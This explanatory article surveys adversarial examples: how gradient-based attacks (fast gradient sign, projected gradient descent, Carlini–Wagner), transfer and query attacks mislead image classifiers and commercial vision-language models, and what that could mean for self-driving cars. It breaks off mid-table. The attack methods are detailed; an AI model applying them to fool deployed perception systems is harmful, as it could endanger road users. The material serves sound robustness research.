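# Adversarial examples in neural networks: imperceptible perturbations and the exposure of control systems

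## Background: image classifiers and control loops

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a neural network gives a wrong output, although the correct answer has not changed. The alteration, or perturbation, is often too slight for a person to notice. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard illustration, in which an attacker adds faint noise to a photograph of a pig and the network outputs "airliner", although a person still sees a pig.

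A mislabelled image of a pig is harmless, but a wrong output can cause harm when a machine acts on it. Neural networks interpret camera images in driver-assistance systems, robotaxis and some robots. Researchers have put printed patterns on street signs and road surfaces to test whether misleading the network also makes the vehicle drive incorrectly. Understanding those experiments requires a rough knowledge of how a network turns an image into an output and how a vehicle turns a stream of outputs into motion.

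### From pixels to a loss

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. An image enters the formula as a list of numbers. Each pixel of a colour image contributes three, for the strength of red, green and blue, commonly on a scale from 0 to 255. Even a small picture of 32 by 32 pixels comes to 3,072 numbers (Stanford, 2025). The list does not mark where one object ends and another begins.

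A classifier takes this list and returns one score for each class in a fixed set. The Stanford slides give a toy example with four pixel values (56, 231, 24 and 2) and three classes. The classifier in the example is linear, which is the simplest kind. For each class, it multiplies every pixel value by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias.

| Class | Weights on the four pixel values | Bias | Score |
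|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.2, −0.5, 0.1, 2.0 | 1.1 | −96.8 |
| Dog | 1.5, 1.3, 2.1, 0.0 | 3.2 | 437.9 |
| Ship | 0.0, 0.25, 0.2, −0.3 | −1.2 | 60.75 |

The cat score, for instance, is 0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8. (The slide gives the ship's score as 61.95, which omits the bias.) Dog has the highest score, so the output is "dog". A deep network stacks many layers of weighted sums, with simple nonlinear functions between them. It may have millions or billions of weights, compared with twelve in this example, but it still turns a list of pixel values into a list of scores.

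Raw scores have no natural scale, so most classifiers end with a step called softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

p(cat) = exp(s_cat) / [exp(s_cat) + exp(s_dog) + exp(s_ship)]

and likewise for the other classes. One can then read the outputs as probabilities, though nothing guarantees that a network which puts 99% on an answer is right 99% of the time.

A loss is a single number that measures how far the output is from the correct answer. Classifiers are usually trained with the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct class. *Object Recognition*, a chapter of an MIT textbook on computer vision, explains that a count of mistakes does not work for training because it is not differentiable, so it cannot be used to find which small adjustment to the weights would help. The cross-entropy loss is about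 0.1 when the probability on the correct class is 0.9, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. If the toy picture shows a cat, softmax puts almost all the probability on the wrong class and the loss is about 535, which is unrealistically large because the weights are made up.

Because the loss varies smoothly, it has a gradient. The gradient with respect to a set of numbers lists how fast the loss would rise if each number alone increased slightly. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to move each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many images.

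The same calculus works when the weights are fixed and the pixels vary. The gradient with respect to the input has one entry per pixel value, which gives the direction and strength of that pixel's effect on the loss. In the toy case, with "cat" as the correct answer, the loss is nearly the dog score minus the cat score, so the input gradient is the dog weights minus the cat weights: 1.3, 1.8, 2.0 and −2.0. Raising the first pixel value by one unit adds 1.3 to the loss, and lowering the fourth by one unit adds 2.0. Changing all four by one unit, each in the direction that increases the loss, adds 7.1.

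In a deep network, these entries change with the image, so they are accurate only close to the current one, but a single backward pass through the network computes them all. Mądry and colleagues describe training as a search for weights that make the loss small, and an attack as a search, with the weights fixed, for a small change to the image that makes the loss large.

### Labels, boxes and steering commands

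A classifier determines only whether an image contains an object of some class, not where the object is or how many there are. *Object Recognition* notes that because the loss does not penalize ignoring location, a network can score well by relying on one part of the object, such as the wheels of a car, or on scenery that happened to appear with the object in the training images.

Engineers use an object detector to locate the things around a vehicle. Amit, Felzenszwalb and Girshick, in *Object Detection*, define the task as finding every instance of the known classes and reporting some form of position for each, commonly a rectangle around the object. An image usually contains few objects, but they could appear at a very large number of positions and sizes. A typical detector scores many candidate rectangles and keeps those above a threshold. It can therefore make errors that a classifier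 cannot. It may score a real pedestrian below the threshold, place a rectangle where there is no object, or identify an object correctly but give the wrong distance to it.

Other networks output an action instead of a list of objects. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys the nine driving programs with open code that teams submitted between 2019 and 2023 to a public competition in CARLA, an urban driving simulator. Four contain a network that outputs commands directly, with steering on a scale from −1 to 1 and braking from 0 to 1. Six contain a network that outputs waypoints, a short list of positions that the car should pass through next, whose spacing also sets the speed. (One program does both.) Errors in these outputs are a matter of degree. Labelling a stop sign as a speed limit is clearly an error, but slightly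 inaccurate steering is part of ordinary driving, so an experimenter has to decide how large a deviation counts as a successful attack.

### One car, one loop

A control loop is a cycle in which a system measures its state, computes an action, acts and measures again. The example here is a car approaching a stopped delivery van on a city street at 50 km/h. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of separate modules, and most of what follows uses that order.

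The camera records a frame. Perception software, now mostly neural networks, finds the van, the lane and the free road surface in it, and estimates the distance to the van. Tracking software then matches these detections with those from earlier frames, so that successive rectangles around the van are treated as one object with a position and a speed. Trackers commonly wait for several matching detections before they report a new object, and they keep tracking a known object for a few frames when the detector misses it. A prediction module forecasts where other road users will be over the next several seconds, and a planner uses the forecast to compute the car's path and speed, in this case for a gentle stop behind the van or a lane change around it.

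The controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. A common type, the PID controller, compares a target, such as the planned speed, with the measured value and computes a correction from three terms: the present error (proportional), the error accumulated so far (integral), and the rate at which the error is changing (derivative). Engineers tune the weight of each term so that the car reaches the target quickly without overshooting or oscillating.

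The car slows, the van appears larger in the next frame, and the cycle repeats. Nebot and Berrio Perez put Tesla's system at 36 cycles a second, or one every 27.7 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels just under 40 centimetres in that time. At that rate, any single frame has little influence, and a stop from city speed draws on dozens of them.

Cameras are also rarely the only source of information. Many vehicles add radar, which measures speed well and works in fog, or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and some compare sensor readings with a stored map. Simple hand-written rules can then act on the network's output. Wong and colleagues describe simulated agents that discard the network's waypoints when these point too far away from the next GPS target on the route, and steer towards the target instead.

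The circular structure matters for testing. When an experimenter runs a network on recorded video, the network's output for one frame has no effect on the next. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this open-loop method to stepping into a video replay, in which the traffic moves but does not react to the car. In a closed-loop test, the outputs move a real or simulated vehicle and so change what the camera records next. An early error may then grow because the car has drifted to a place with a worse view, or it may disappear as the car gets closer and the view improves.

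### Where learned models sit today

Few current systems follow the classical chain exactly, but it is a useful guide. Ordinary driver assistance uses learned models mainly for perception. Mobileye, a supplier, reported for 2025 that its chips were in more than 230 million vehicles and that its camera software combines neural networks with model-based techniques, partly so that one can catch the other's errors. Such perception supports features such as automatic emergency braking, lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, but the human driver remains responsible throughout.

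Robotaxis carry no driver, and learned networks handle much more of the chain from sensing to driving. Waymo, which operates the largest robotaxi service in the United States, once relied on many small modules, including separate ones for pedestrians, car tracking and traffic lights. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the three networks that replaced them. The first fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time into objects and learned descriptions of them. The second, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle on the road ahead. Both feed the third, which predicts what other road users will do and proposes a trajectory. A separate onboard layer checks each proposal against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. Waymo calls this layer AI-based as well, so it is not a purely hand-written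 safeguard.

End-to-end driving relies most heavily on neural networks, with one trained network mapping sensor data to a planned path or to steering and braking. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is the most widely used example. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence for regulators in Europe, describes a system that has a neural network at its core, views the road through eight cameras, and has been used for 6.5 billion miles of driving. The page also classes the system as Level 2 on the industry's scale of automation, which means that a human driver must watch the road and intervene when necessary. Nvidia runs an end-to-end network beside a conventional rule-based system, and a monitor hands control to the rule-based system if confidence in the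 network drops.

How much these designs differ is disputed, and the companies have a commercial interest in the answer. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, warned that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that Waymo's three networks also train end to end, in the sense that errors in the final trajectory are used to correct all three. The article also suggests that Tesla and the British firm Wayve may play down the modules in their own software. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a research survey, calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded.

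For someone who wants to mislead a vehicle, what lies between the camera image and the wheels matters more than the label. In a car with basic assistance, that includes a driver who is already driving. In a Waymo, it includes two other kinds of sensor and a check on the trajectory. In a Tesla, it includes a person who is supposed to be watching.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that adversarial examples make vehicles and robots dangerous combines the five premises below. For an attack to cause harm this way, all five must hold for the same attack on the same occasion. An experiment can support one premise and leave the others open. For example, a classifier's mislabeling of a stored photograph is evidence only for the first.

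1. A small change to the input can make a network's output wrong.
2. Nobody who could intervene notices the change.
3. An attacker can deliver the change through a real sensor, by altering the scene in front of a camera, for example, without access to the image file.
4. The error survives the rest of the system, including tracking, other sensors, planning, control and any safety checks.
5. The action that results is dangerous.

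## What an adversarial example is and how one is computed

The first premise, that a small change to the input can make a network's output wrong, is testable only once "small" and "wrong" have exact meanings. Researchers write the original input as x, its correct class as y and the perturbation as δ. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give the two standard conditions for calling x + δ an adversarial example:

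1. The class with the highest probability for x + δ is not y.
2. ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The size of the perturbation, measured by a stated norm, is no larger than the perturbation budget ε.

The result must also be a valid image, so every pixel value has to stay between 0 and 255, or between 0 and 1 on the rescaled range that most papers use.

A norm turns a list of changes into one number. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also use the L0 norm, which counts the altered pixels. They say that none of the three perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person.

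Which of two perturbations is larger can depend on the norm. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Shifting them all by one brightness level, 1/255, gives an L∞ norm of 0.004 and an L2 norm of about 1.5. Changing one value from zero to its maximum gives 1 under both norms. The uniform shift is therefore much smaller than the single-value change under L∞, but larger under L2. An attack's success rate means little unless both the norm and ε are given. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, the most common choice is an L∞ budget of 8/255.

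Neither condition covers the correct label for the altered image, which the definition assumes is still y. That assumption fails if the budget is large enough. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may change each value by more than half the range can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which neither a classifier nor a person could label. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, and Mądry and colleagues concluded that its test attack was too weak. *When Not to Classify* (2017) adds an explicit third condition, that the changed decision must disagree with a human consensus. Experimenters usually pick a small ε and assume that the correct label hasn't changed.

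### Failures that resemble adversarial examples

Networks also fail on pictures with random noise, but these are not adversarial examples, because nobody chose the noise for its effect on the network. A less clear case is an attacker who tries thousands of random patterns and keeps one that works. The result counts as adversarial because the attacker selected the pattern deliberately. Some practical attacks work roughly this way.

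Fog, motion blur and dirt on a lens can cause errors without an attacker, and researchers call these natural corruptions. Someone might also photograph a road sign throughout the day and find the hour at which low sun makes a classifier misread it. That photograph is not an adversarial example, even if it could be used to cause harm, because the person chose the input without altering it. Shining a lamp on the sign to produce the same glare would count, because it alters the input.

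Other images have no correct answer to preserve. Salvatore and colleagues start from random noise and adjust it until a network assigns more than 90% probability to a class such as "cat", while a person still sees only noise. Carlini and Wagner's digit classifier labelled an unaltered, completely black image "1" and an unaltered, completely white one "8". A classifier that must choose one of ten digits cannot reject such an input, but an object detector can report nothing. If a pattern on an empty wall causes a detector to report a pedestrian, the pattern has made the output wrong, because the correct answer is that there is no pedestrian. This kind of attack, called an appearing attack, therefore fits the definition.

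An attacker can also corrupt a network's training data. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) calls this poisoning and distinguishes it from evasion, in which the attacker alters only the inputs to a finished model. Backdoors have features of both. The attacker adds training pictures in which a small sticker always accompanies a wrong label, and later puts the same sticker on a real object. A picture of that object can satisfy all three conditions, but researchers still class backdoors as poisoning because the attacker created the weakness instead of finding one that was already there.

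A classifier gets some images wrong without any perturbation. Carlini and Wagner note that if a classifier is right 80% of the time, an attacker who will accept any wrong label doesn't need to alter the other 20% of images. Formal definitions often exclude these images by requiring that the network classify the original input x correctly. Measurements of accuracy under attack count them as failures, so one has to compare those measurements with the network's accuracy on unaltered images.

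### From spam filters to deep networks

Biggio and Roli trace the first work on adversarial examples to 2004 and 2005, when Dalvi and colleagues, and then Lowd and Meek, studied attacks on spam filters. Many accounts date the subject from the discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks in 2013 and 2014, which Biggio and Roli call the field's main misconception. The spam filters were linear classifiers that added up a weight for each word. A spammer could misspell words typical of spam, or add words typical of legitimate mail, to move the total across the threshold. The recipient could see these changes, but the spammer only needed the message to stay readable and get through the filter.

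*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) replaced such tricks with a general method. The attacker computes the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the input, uses it to change the input slightly so that it scores as less malicious, and repeats this up to a maximum distance from the original. The method works on any classifier whose score varies smoothly with its input, including a neural network.

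The main test used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The classifiers counted how often about 100 keywords occurred in each file. Removing content from a PDF risks breaking it, so the attack could only add keywords. A linear classifier missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. The attack mostly raised the count of the keyword with the most favourable weight, because the best direction of change in a linear model is the same for every file.

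Biggio and colleagues found that neural networks seemed much more robust in this test because the attack's search was failing. The networks' score was nearly flat around many malicious files, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped almost at once. Adding a second term to the search objective, which pulled the file towards known harmless ones, got the search moving again, and many more files evaded detection. Researchers mistook failed gradient searches for robustness many more times in the following decade.

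The second term also illustrates the problem with the third condition. In a demonstration on handwritten digits, the attack without this term turned a "3" into an image that the classifier labeled "7" but that looked only slightly like one. With the term, the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits, so it was no longer obvious that "7" was a mistake.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example" and brought the problem to deep image classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) credits them with the first attack on such networks. For a chosen wrong class t, they looked for the altered image x′ that minimises

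c · ‖x′ − x‖² + loss(x′, t)

with all pixel values in the valid range. The first term keeps the image close to the original, and the second becomes small when the network assigns a high probability to t. A general-purpose optimisation algorithm called L-BFGS does the search, which one repeats with different values of the constant c to find the smallest perturbation that works. In one set of photographs, the network labelled every altered picture "ostrich".

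Szegedy and colleagues also compared their perturbations with random noise. Noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified. Adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly a sixteenth of that noise, left none correctly classified. Networks with a different architecture, or trained on different images, often misclassified the same altered pictures, so the errors were not peculiar to one network's weights.

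### Why many tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows how the direction of a perturbation can matter much more than its size. Let s be the score of one wrong class minus the score of the correct class, so the output is wrong once s exceeds zero. Because s is a weighted sum of the pixel values, adding a perturbation δ changes s by the sum of the entries in δ, with the same weights.

Suppose that the image has 150,528 values and that every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. The attacker may change each value by at most 1/255. Someone who knows the weights raises each value that has a positive weight and lowers each value that has a negative one. Every change then pushes s upwards, and the total is

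150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

Now give the changes the same size but random signs. About half push s up and half push it down, and most of this cancels. The typical size of a sum of n such terms is √n times one term, and √150,528 is about 388, so the total is around

388 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015.

The two perturbations are exactly the same size in either norm, but the aligned one moves the score 388 times as far as the random one. That factor is the square root of the number of inputs.

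With two classes and a softmax output, a change of 5.9 divides the odds in favour of the correct class by about 365. This would reduce a 99% probability for the correct class to about 21%. The random perturbation would lower the 99% by less than 0.02 percentage points.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) put this in general form in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a model has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m, an aligned perturbation changes the score by εmn. This change grows with n even though the perturbation's L∞ norm stays the same. On a digit image with 784 pixels, weights of the same average magnitude and the same ε would change the score by only 0.03.

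The example slightly overstates what an attacker can do, because a pixel that is already completely white cannot become brighter. It also assumes a linear model, whereas deep networks are nonlinear. Researchers dispute whether near-linear behaviour explains why deep networks have adversarial examples, but the calculation does suggest a quick way to look for them.

### Three ways to compute a perturbation

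**The fast gradient sign method.** Goodfellow and colleagues treat the loss of a deep network as if it were linear near the current image. The attacker computes the input gradient of the loss for the correct label y and uses only its signs:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Each pixel value moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss, as in the four-pixel cat example. This raises a linear loss as much as any change within the L∞ budget can. A deep network's loss is not linear, so there the method approximates the change that raises the loss most.

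It was good enough for many networks of the time. At ε = 0.25, a quarter of the pixel range, a simple softmax classifier of handwritten digits got 99.9% of the altered images wrong. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. A change that large is noticeable, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that it is fair for digits, because each pixel in effect records ink or no ink and people can still read the result. They also changed the output of GoogLeNet, a network for photographs, with ε = 0.007.

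The gradient is accurate only near the starting image, so a single large step may take the attacker far in a direction that no longer helps. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that the error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, stayed between about 63% and 69% as the budget rose from 2 to 32 brightness levels.

**Projected gradient descent.** The remedy is to approach the largest loss within the budget in many small steps, with a new gradient after each one. As Mądry and colleagues write it, each step has the form

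xₖ₊₁ = Π[xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ, y))]

where α is the step size. The projection Π puts any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original back at the limit. The search normally starts from a random point within the budget. (The name says descent, although the loss goes up, because maximising the loss is the same as minimising its negative.) A typical setting for CIFAR-10 is a budget of 8 brightness levels and seven steps of 2. Seven steps could carry a pixel value 14 levels away, so the projection does real work.

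The procedure might stop at a poor solution, since a deep network's loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at widely separated points, but the loss at those points was nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack that relies on gradients alone would do significantly better. The conjecture is based on experiments, not a proof, and it assumes that the gradients carry useful information.

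**The Carlini–Wagner formulation.** Both methods above fix the budget and look for the largest loss. Carlini and Wagner instead looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label t. They minimise

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

where f is zero or negative exactly when the network outputs t. They tried seven versions of f. The best was built on the network's raw scores Z, before softmax:

f(x′) = max(largest Z among the other classes − Z for class t, −κ)

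With κ = 0, the objective does not reward raising the score of t any further once it is the highest. A larger κ rewards a wrong answer with a wider margin. A binary search sets the constant c. Carlini and Wagner also express the pixel values through a smooth function whose output always stays in the valid range, so the attack doesn't have to clip them after every step.

The choice of f made a threefold difference to the size of the perturbations. Cross-entropy loss, the usual choice until then, did worst because it uses softmax probabilities. When a network assigns nearly 100% probability to the correct class, the target's probability barely responds to a small change in the image, so the gradient is tiny at first and then grows very fast. The raw scores change much more evenly as the image changes.

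On Inception v3, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs, the attack succeeded on all 1,000 test images. The average L∞ norm of the perturbation was 0.004, or about one brightness level, when any wrong label would do, 0.006 for a label chosen at random, and 0.01 for the hardest of 100 sampled labels. Carlini and Wagner describe the result as flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel value, which fits the first average, but the other two are slightly larger. No attack took longer than a few minutes per image.

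### Other goals and less access

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce one that the attacker has chosen. An attacker may only need a stop sign to be misclassified, or may need it to be classified as a particular speed limit. Gradient methods need only a small change to become targeted, because the attacker can lower the loss for the target label instead of raising the loss for the correct one. Targeted attacks are much harder to carry out in a single step, however. In Carlini and Wagner's comparison on Inception v3, the fast gradient sign method produced a randomly chosen label on 2% of images, even though they searched for the best ε in each case, while an iterated version did so on 99%.

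A universal perturbation is a single pattern that misleads a network on many images, rather than a separate one for each image, so an attacker could prepare it in advance. Linear models always have one, because their gradient does not depend on the image. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten threes from sevens. Adding one fixed pattern to the threes and subtracting it from the sevens, at ε = 0.25, raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Deep networks are not guaranteed to have a universal perturbation, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found one for the network ResNet-152 in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017). It changed each pixel by at most 10 brightness levels and altered the network's output on 84% of ImageNet test photographs that had not been used to compute it.

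The methods also assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients. Carmakers do not normally publish their networks' weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and has two main options, transfer and queries.

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the adversarial example on a substitute network and applies it to the real target, hoping that both make the same error. Success depends heavily on the substitute. Mądry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist perturbations and that classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Seven steps of projected gradient descent on the network itself reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. The same attack reduced it to 64.2% when computed on a separate copy trained the same way, but only to 86.0% when computed on a copy with ordinary training. A transfer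 attack may therefore fail only because the attacker picked a poor substitute.

An attacker who can query the target can train a better substitute model. In the PDF experiment, Biggio and colleagues simulated an attacker who did not know the target's weights or training data but could submit 100 files and record the labels. A substitute trained on those labels let the attacker evade the target nearly as often as full knowledge did. Other attacks use no substitute and instead submit altered images one at a time, keeping the changes that lower the reported confidence in the correct class. Testing each of an image's 150,528 pixel values separately would take that many queries, so these attacks usually change random blocks of pixels together.

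Biggio and Roli object to describing such an attacker as having no knowledge. Someone attacking an image classifier knows that the inputs are pixels and roughly what the training pictures show. Someone attacking a malware detector has to find out what the detector examines, because changing anything else has no effect. Query attacks also require many outputs from the target system. An attacker can easily get these from an online service, but to get them from the camera software in somebody else's car, the attacker would have to buy the same model of car and find a way to read the software's outputs.

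### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can check every perturbation, so experimenters run the strongest attacks they have and count the images on which all of them fail. The attacks may fail because no adversarial example exists within the budget, or because they missed one that does. Apart from sampling error, the measured figure can therefore be too high but not too low, which is why Salvatore and colleagues call it an upper bound on the true value.

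A network's measured accuracy falls when someone repeats a test with a better attack. For example, the same CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues has an accuracy of 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under projected gradient descent with seven steps, and 45.8% with twenty steps.

A defence called defensive distillation is a more dramatic case. It trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first, using a softmax that divides the raw scores by a large constant during training. In the original tests, this reduced the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then found adversarial examples for every image they tried, with perturbations about as small as those needed on an undefended network. They traced the earlier result to the raw scores, which were about 100 times larger than usual once the constant was removed for use. Softmax therefore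 gave the top class almost exactly 100%, and the computer rounded the gradient to zero. With no gradient to follow, existing attacks failed, as the PDF attack had failed on flat regions three years earlier.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to make such errors harder. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, so that a researcher cannot weaken the test by tuning it badly:

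- The first is projected gradient descent with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and halves them if too few steps have raised the loss or if progress has stopped, then continues from the best point so far.
- The second uses the same search with a different loss and aims in turn at nine wrong classes. The loss compares differences between raw scores as a ratio, so multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves it unchanged and does not hide the gradient.
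- The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses into a wrong class, again for nine targets.
- The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It gets 5,000 queries per image and can therefore succeed where a defence has only made the gradients useless.

An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks in the ensemble fail. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers that proposed defences. Measured robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower for 13 models. Some of the papers had overestimated robustness even though they tried to follow published guidelines for testing defences.

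AutoAttack is only a set of attacks, and Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test for new defences. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, had more than 120 defended models by 2022. It lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest accuracy under any known attack, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes. A lower bound on a model's accuracy under attack requires a mathematical proof that no perturbation in the budget works.

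The uncertainty hardly matters for networks with ordinary training. Salvatore and colleagues tested one that classified 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its measured robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255 was 0%, and because this measurement is an upper bound, the true value must also be 0%.

### Current vision-language models

Most of these experiments used small classifiers that are now years old. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are far larger and learn from far more data. They typically contain a vision encoder, a network that converts the image into a list of numbers for the language model to use. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) attacks only the encoder, which avoids computing gradients through the whole model, and concludes that current models remain vulnerable.

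The weights of the leading commercial models are secret, so outsiders must rely on transfer or queries. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4. Direct transfer was less effective on these models, which differ more from the available substitutes, and a stronger test required several substitutes and random variations of the input.

In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (November 2026) tested a targeted, transfer-only attack on newer models. The attack takes a source image and an unrelated target image, then alters the source within an L∞ budget of 16/255 until five public vision encoders represent it similarly to the target. A commercial model that was not used to compute the alteration is then asked for a short caption of the altered image. Another language model compares this caption with the commercial model's caption for the target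 image on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as success.

| Model | Success on ImageNet photographs | Success on ObjectNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36.8% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.1% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50.7% | 36.1% |

Accidental matches are unlikely to explain these rates, because an older and much weaker attack passed the same test on only 0.4% of ImageNet pairs on six open models. The lower rates on ObjectNet, a separate collection of photographs, suggest that the results depend substantially on the choice of test images. Shahgir and colleagues switched the models' reasoning off or set it to low effort, so the figures may not hold for a model that reasons at length about an image.

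These attacks on stored image files are relevant only to the first premise, and their success depends on a large perturbation budget. With three encoders as substitutes, the attack succeeded on an average of 69.0% of ImageNet pairs across the six open models with a budget of 16/255, and on 25.4% with a budget of 8/255.

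## What "imperceptible" means and when an attacker needs it

The second premise is that nobody who could intervene notices the change. Papers often call adversarial perturbations imperceptible, but they use the word for images that look very different from one another. The transfer attack on commercial vision-language models, for example, had a budget of 16/255, and noise of that strength is visible in many photographs. An alteration can escape people's notice in at least four senses:

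- Indistinguishable: a person who sees the altered image beside the original cannot tell them apart.
- Natural-looking: a person who sees only the altered image does not realise that anyone has altered it.
- Class-preserving: a person can see the alteration but still gives the object its correct label.
- Unsuspicious: a person can see the alteration but takes it for something ordinary, such as dirt or graffiti.

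Four kinds of attack compare as follows.

| Alteration | Indistinguishable | Natural-looking | Class-preserving | Unsuspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise (1/255) | Yes, to almost everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strong noise (16/255) | Often not | Often | Yes | Often, because it resembles a poor camera or heavy compression |
| Stickers on a stop sign | No | No | Yes | Often, because it resembles vandalism |
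| Infrared light on a stop sign | Yes, to the naked eye | Yes, to the naked eye | Yes | Yes, until someone looks at the recording |

The last row depends on who is looking, and whether they are looking at the sign itself or at video of it. Some cameras register infrared light that people cannot see, so a pedestrian beside the sign sees nothing unusual, while an engineer who later reviews the video may see a bright patch.

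The definition of an adversarial example requires only that the alteration leave the input's true class unchanged. The second premise can hold if the alteration doesn't arouse suspicion. Neither requires the change to be invisible, but most research on adversarial examples has used "imperceptible" in that strictest sense.

### Why research began with the strictest sense

An experimenter who alters 10,000 test images needs a correct label for each one, and asking people to supply the labels is slow and expensive. If nobody can see the change, the correct label stays the same and the experimenter can reuse it. A limit on the norm of the change turns this reasoning into a rule that a program can check at every step of an attack.

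The other reason for making perturbations imperceptible was security. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives the example of a person who wears a disguise at an airport to mislead a face-recognition system. If the staff recognise the disguise, they can detain the person, and the network's mistake does no harm. Staff cannot intervene in this way if they cannot see the attack.

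A norm therefore serves both to keep the label correct and to keep the attacker hidden. A very small budget does both, but a larger one may preserve the label and still make the attack obvious. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) calls norms the de facto standard and notes that researchers use them either as a substitute for human perception or as a somewhat arbitrary limit on what the attacker can do.

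Goodfellow and colleagues favoured the L∞ norm because digital devices store brightness in steps and discard any change smaller than one step. That reason had little to do with eyesight, and *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls the norm "a reasonable but arbitrary choice", since what a person sees also depends on how many pixels change.

Some of the researchers who popularised adversarial examples have objected to making imperceptibility part of the definition. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) call this a common misunderstanding. They argue that it would rule out adversarial examples for people, because any image that changes a person's answer must also change what the person perceives.

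### Where norms and human vision disagree

Hardly anyone will notice if a photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel. But some pixels along sharp edges between black and white change from one extreme to the other, so the L∞ norm of the change reaches 1, its maximum. Sharif and colleagues report measurements for two small photographs, one of a dog and one of a horse, after slight shifts and rotations. A network labelled the altered dog picture "cat" and the altered horse picture "truck". At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each picture had changed, the L∞ norm was at least 0.87, and the L2 norm was at least 15.83. The usual L∞ budget of 8/255 is about 0.03, and no perturbation within it can have an L2 norm above 1.74. A defence limited to this budget therefore does not cover the altered pictures.

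Norms also fail in the opposite direction, because a change with a modest norm can alter what people see. Sharif and colleagues tested this with 399 people, who each labeled 25 images by choosing from ten labels. One group saw unaltered images, another saw ordinary adversarial examples, and a further group saw images the researchers designed to mislead both people and the network, with a similar or equal norm.

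| Norm and images | Size of change | Correct on unaltered images | Correct on ordinary adversarial examples | Correct on images designed to mislead people too |
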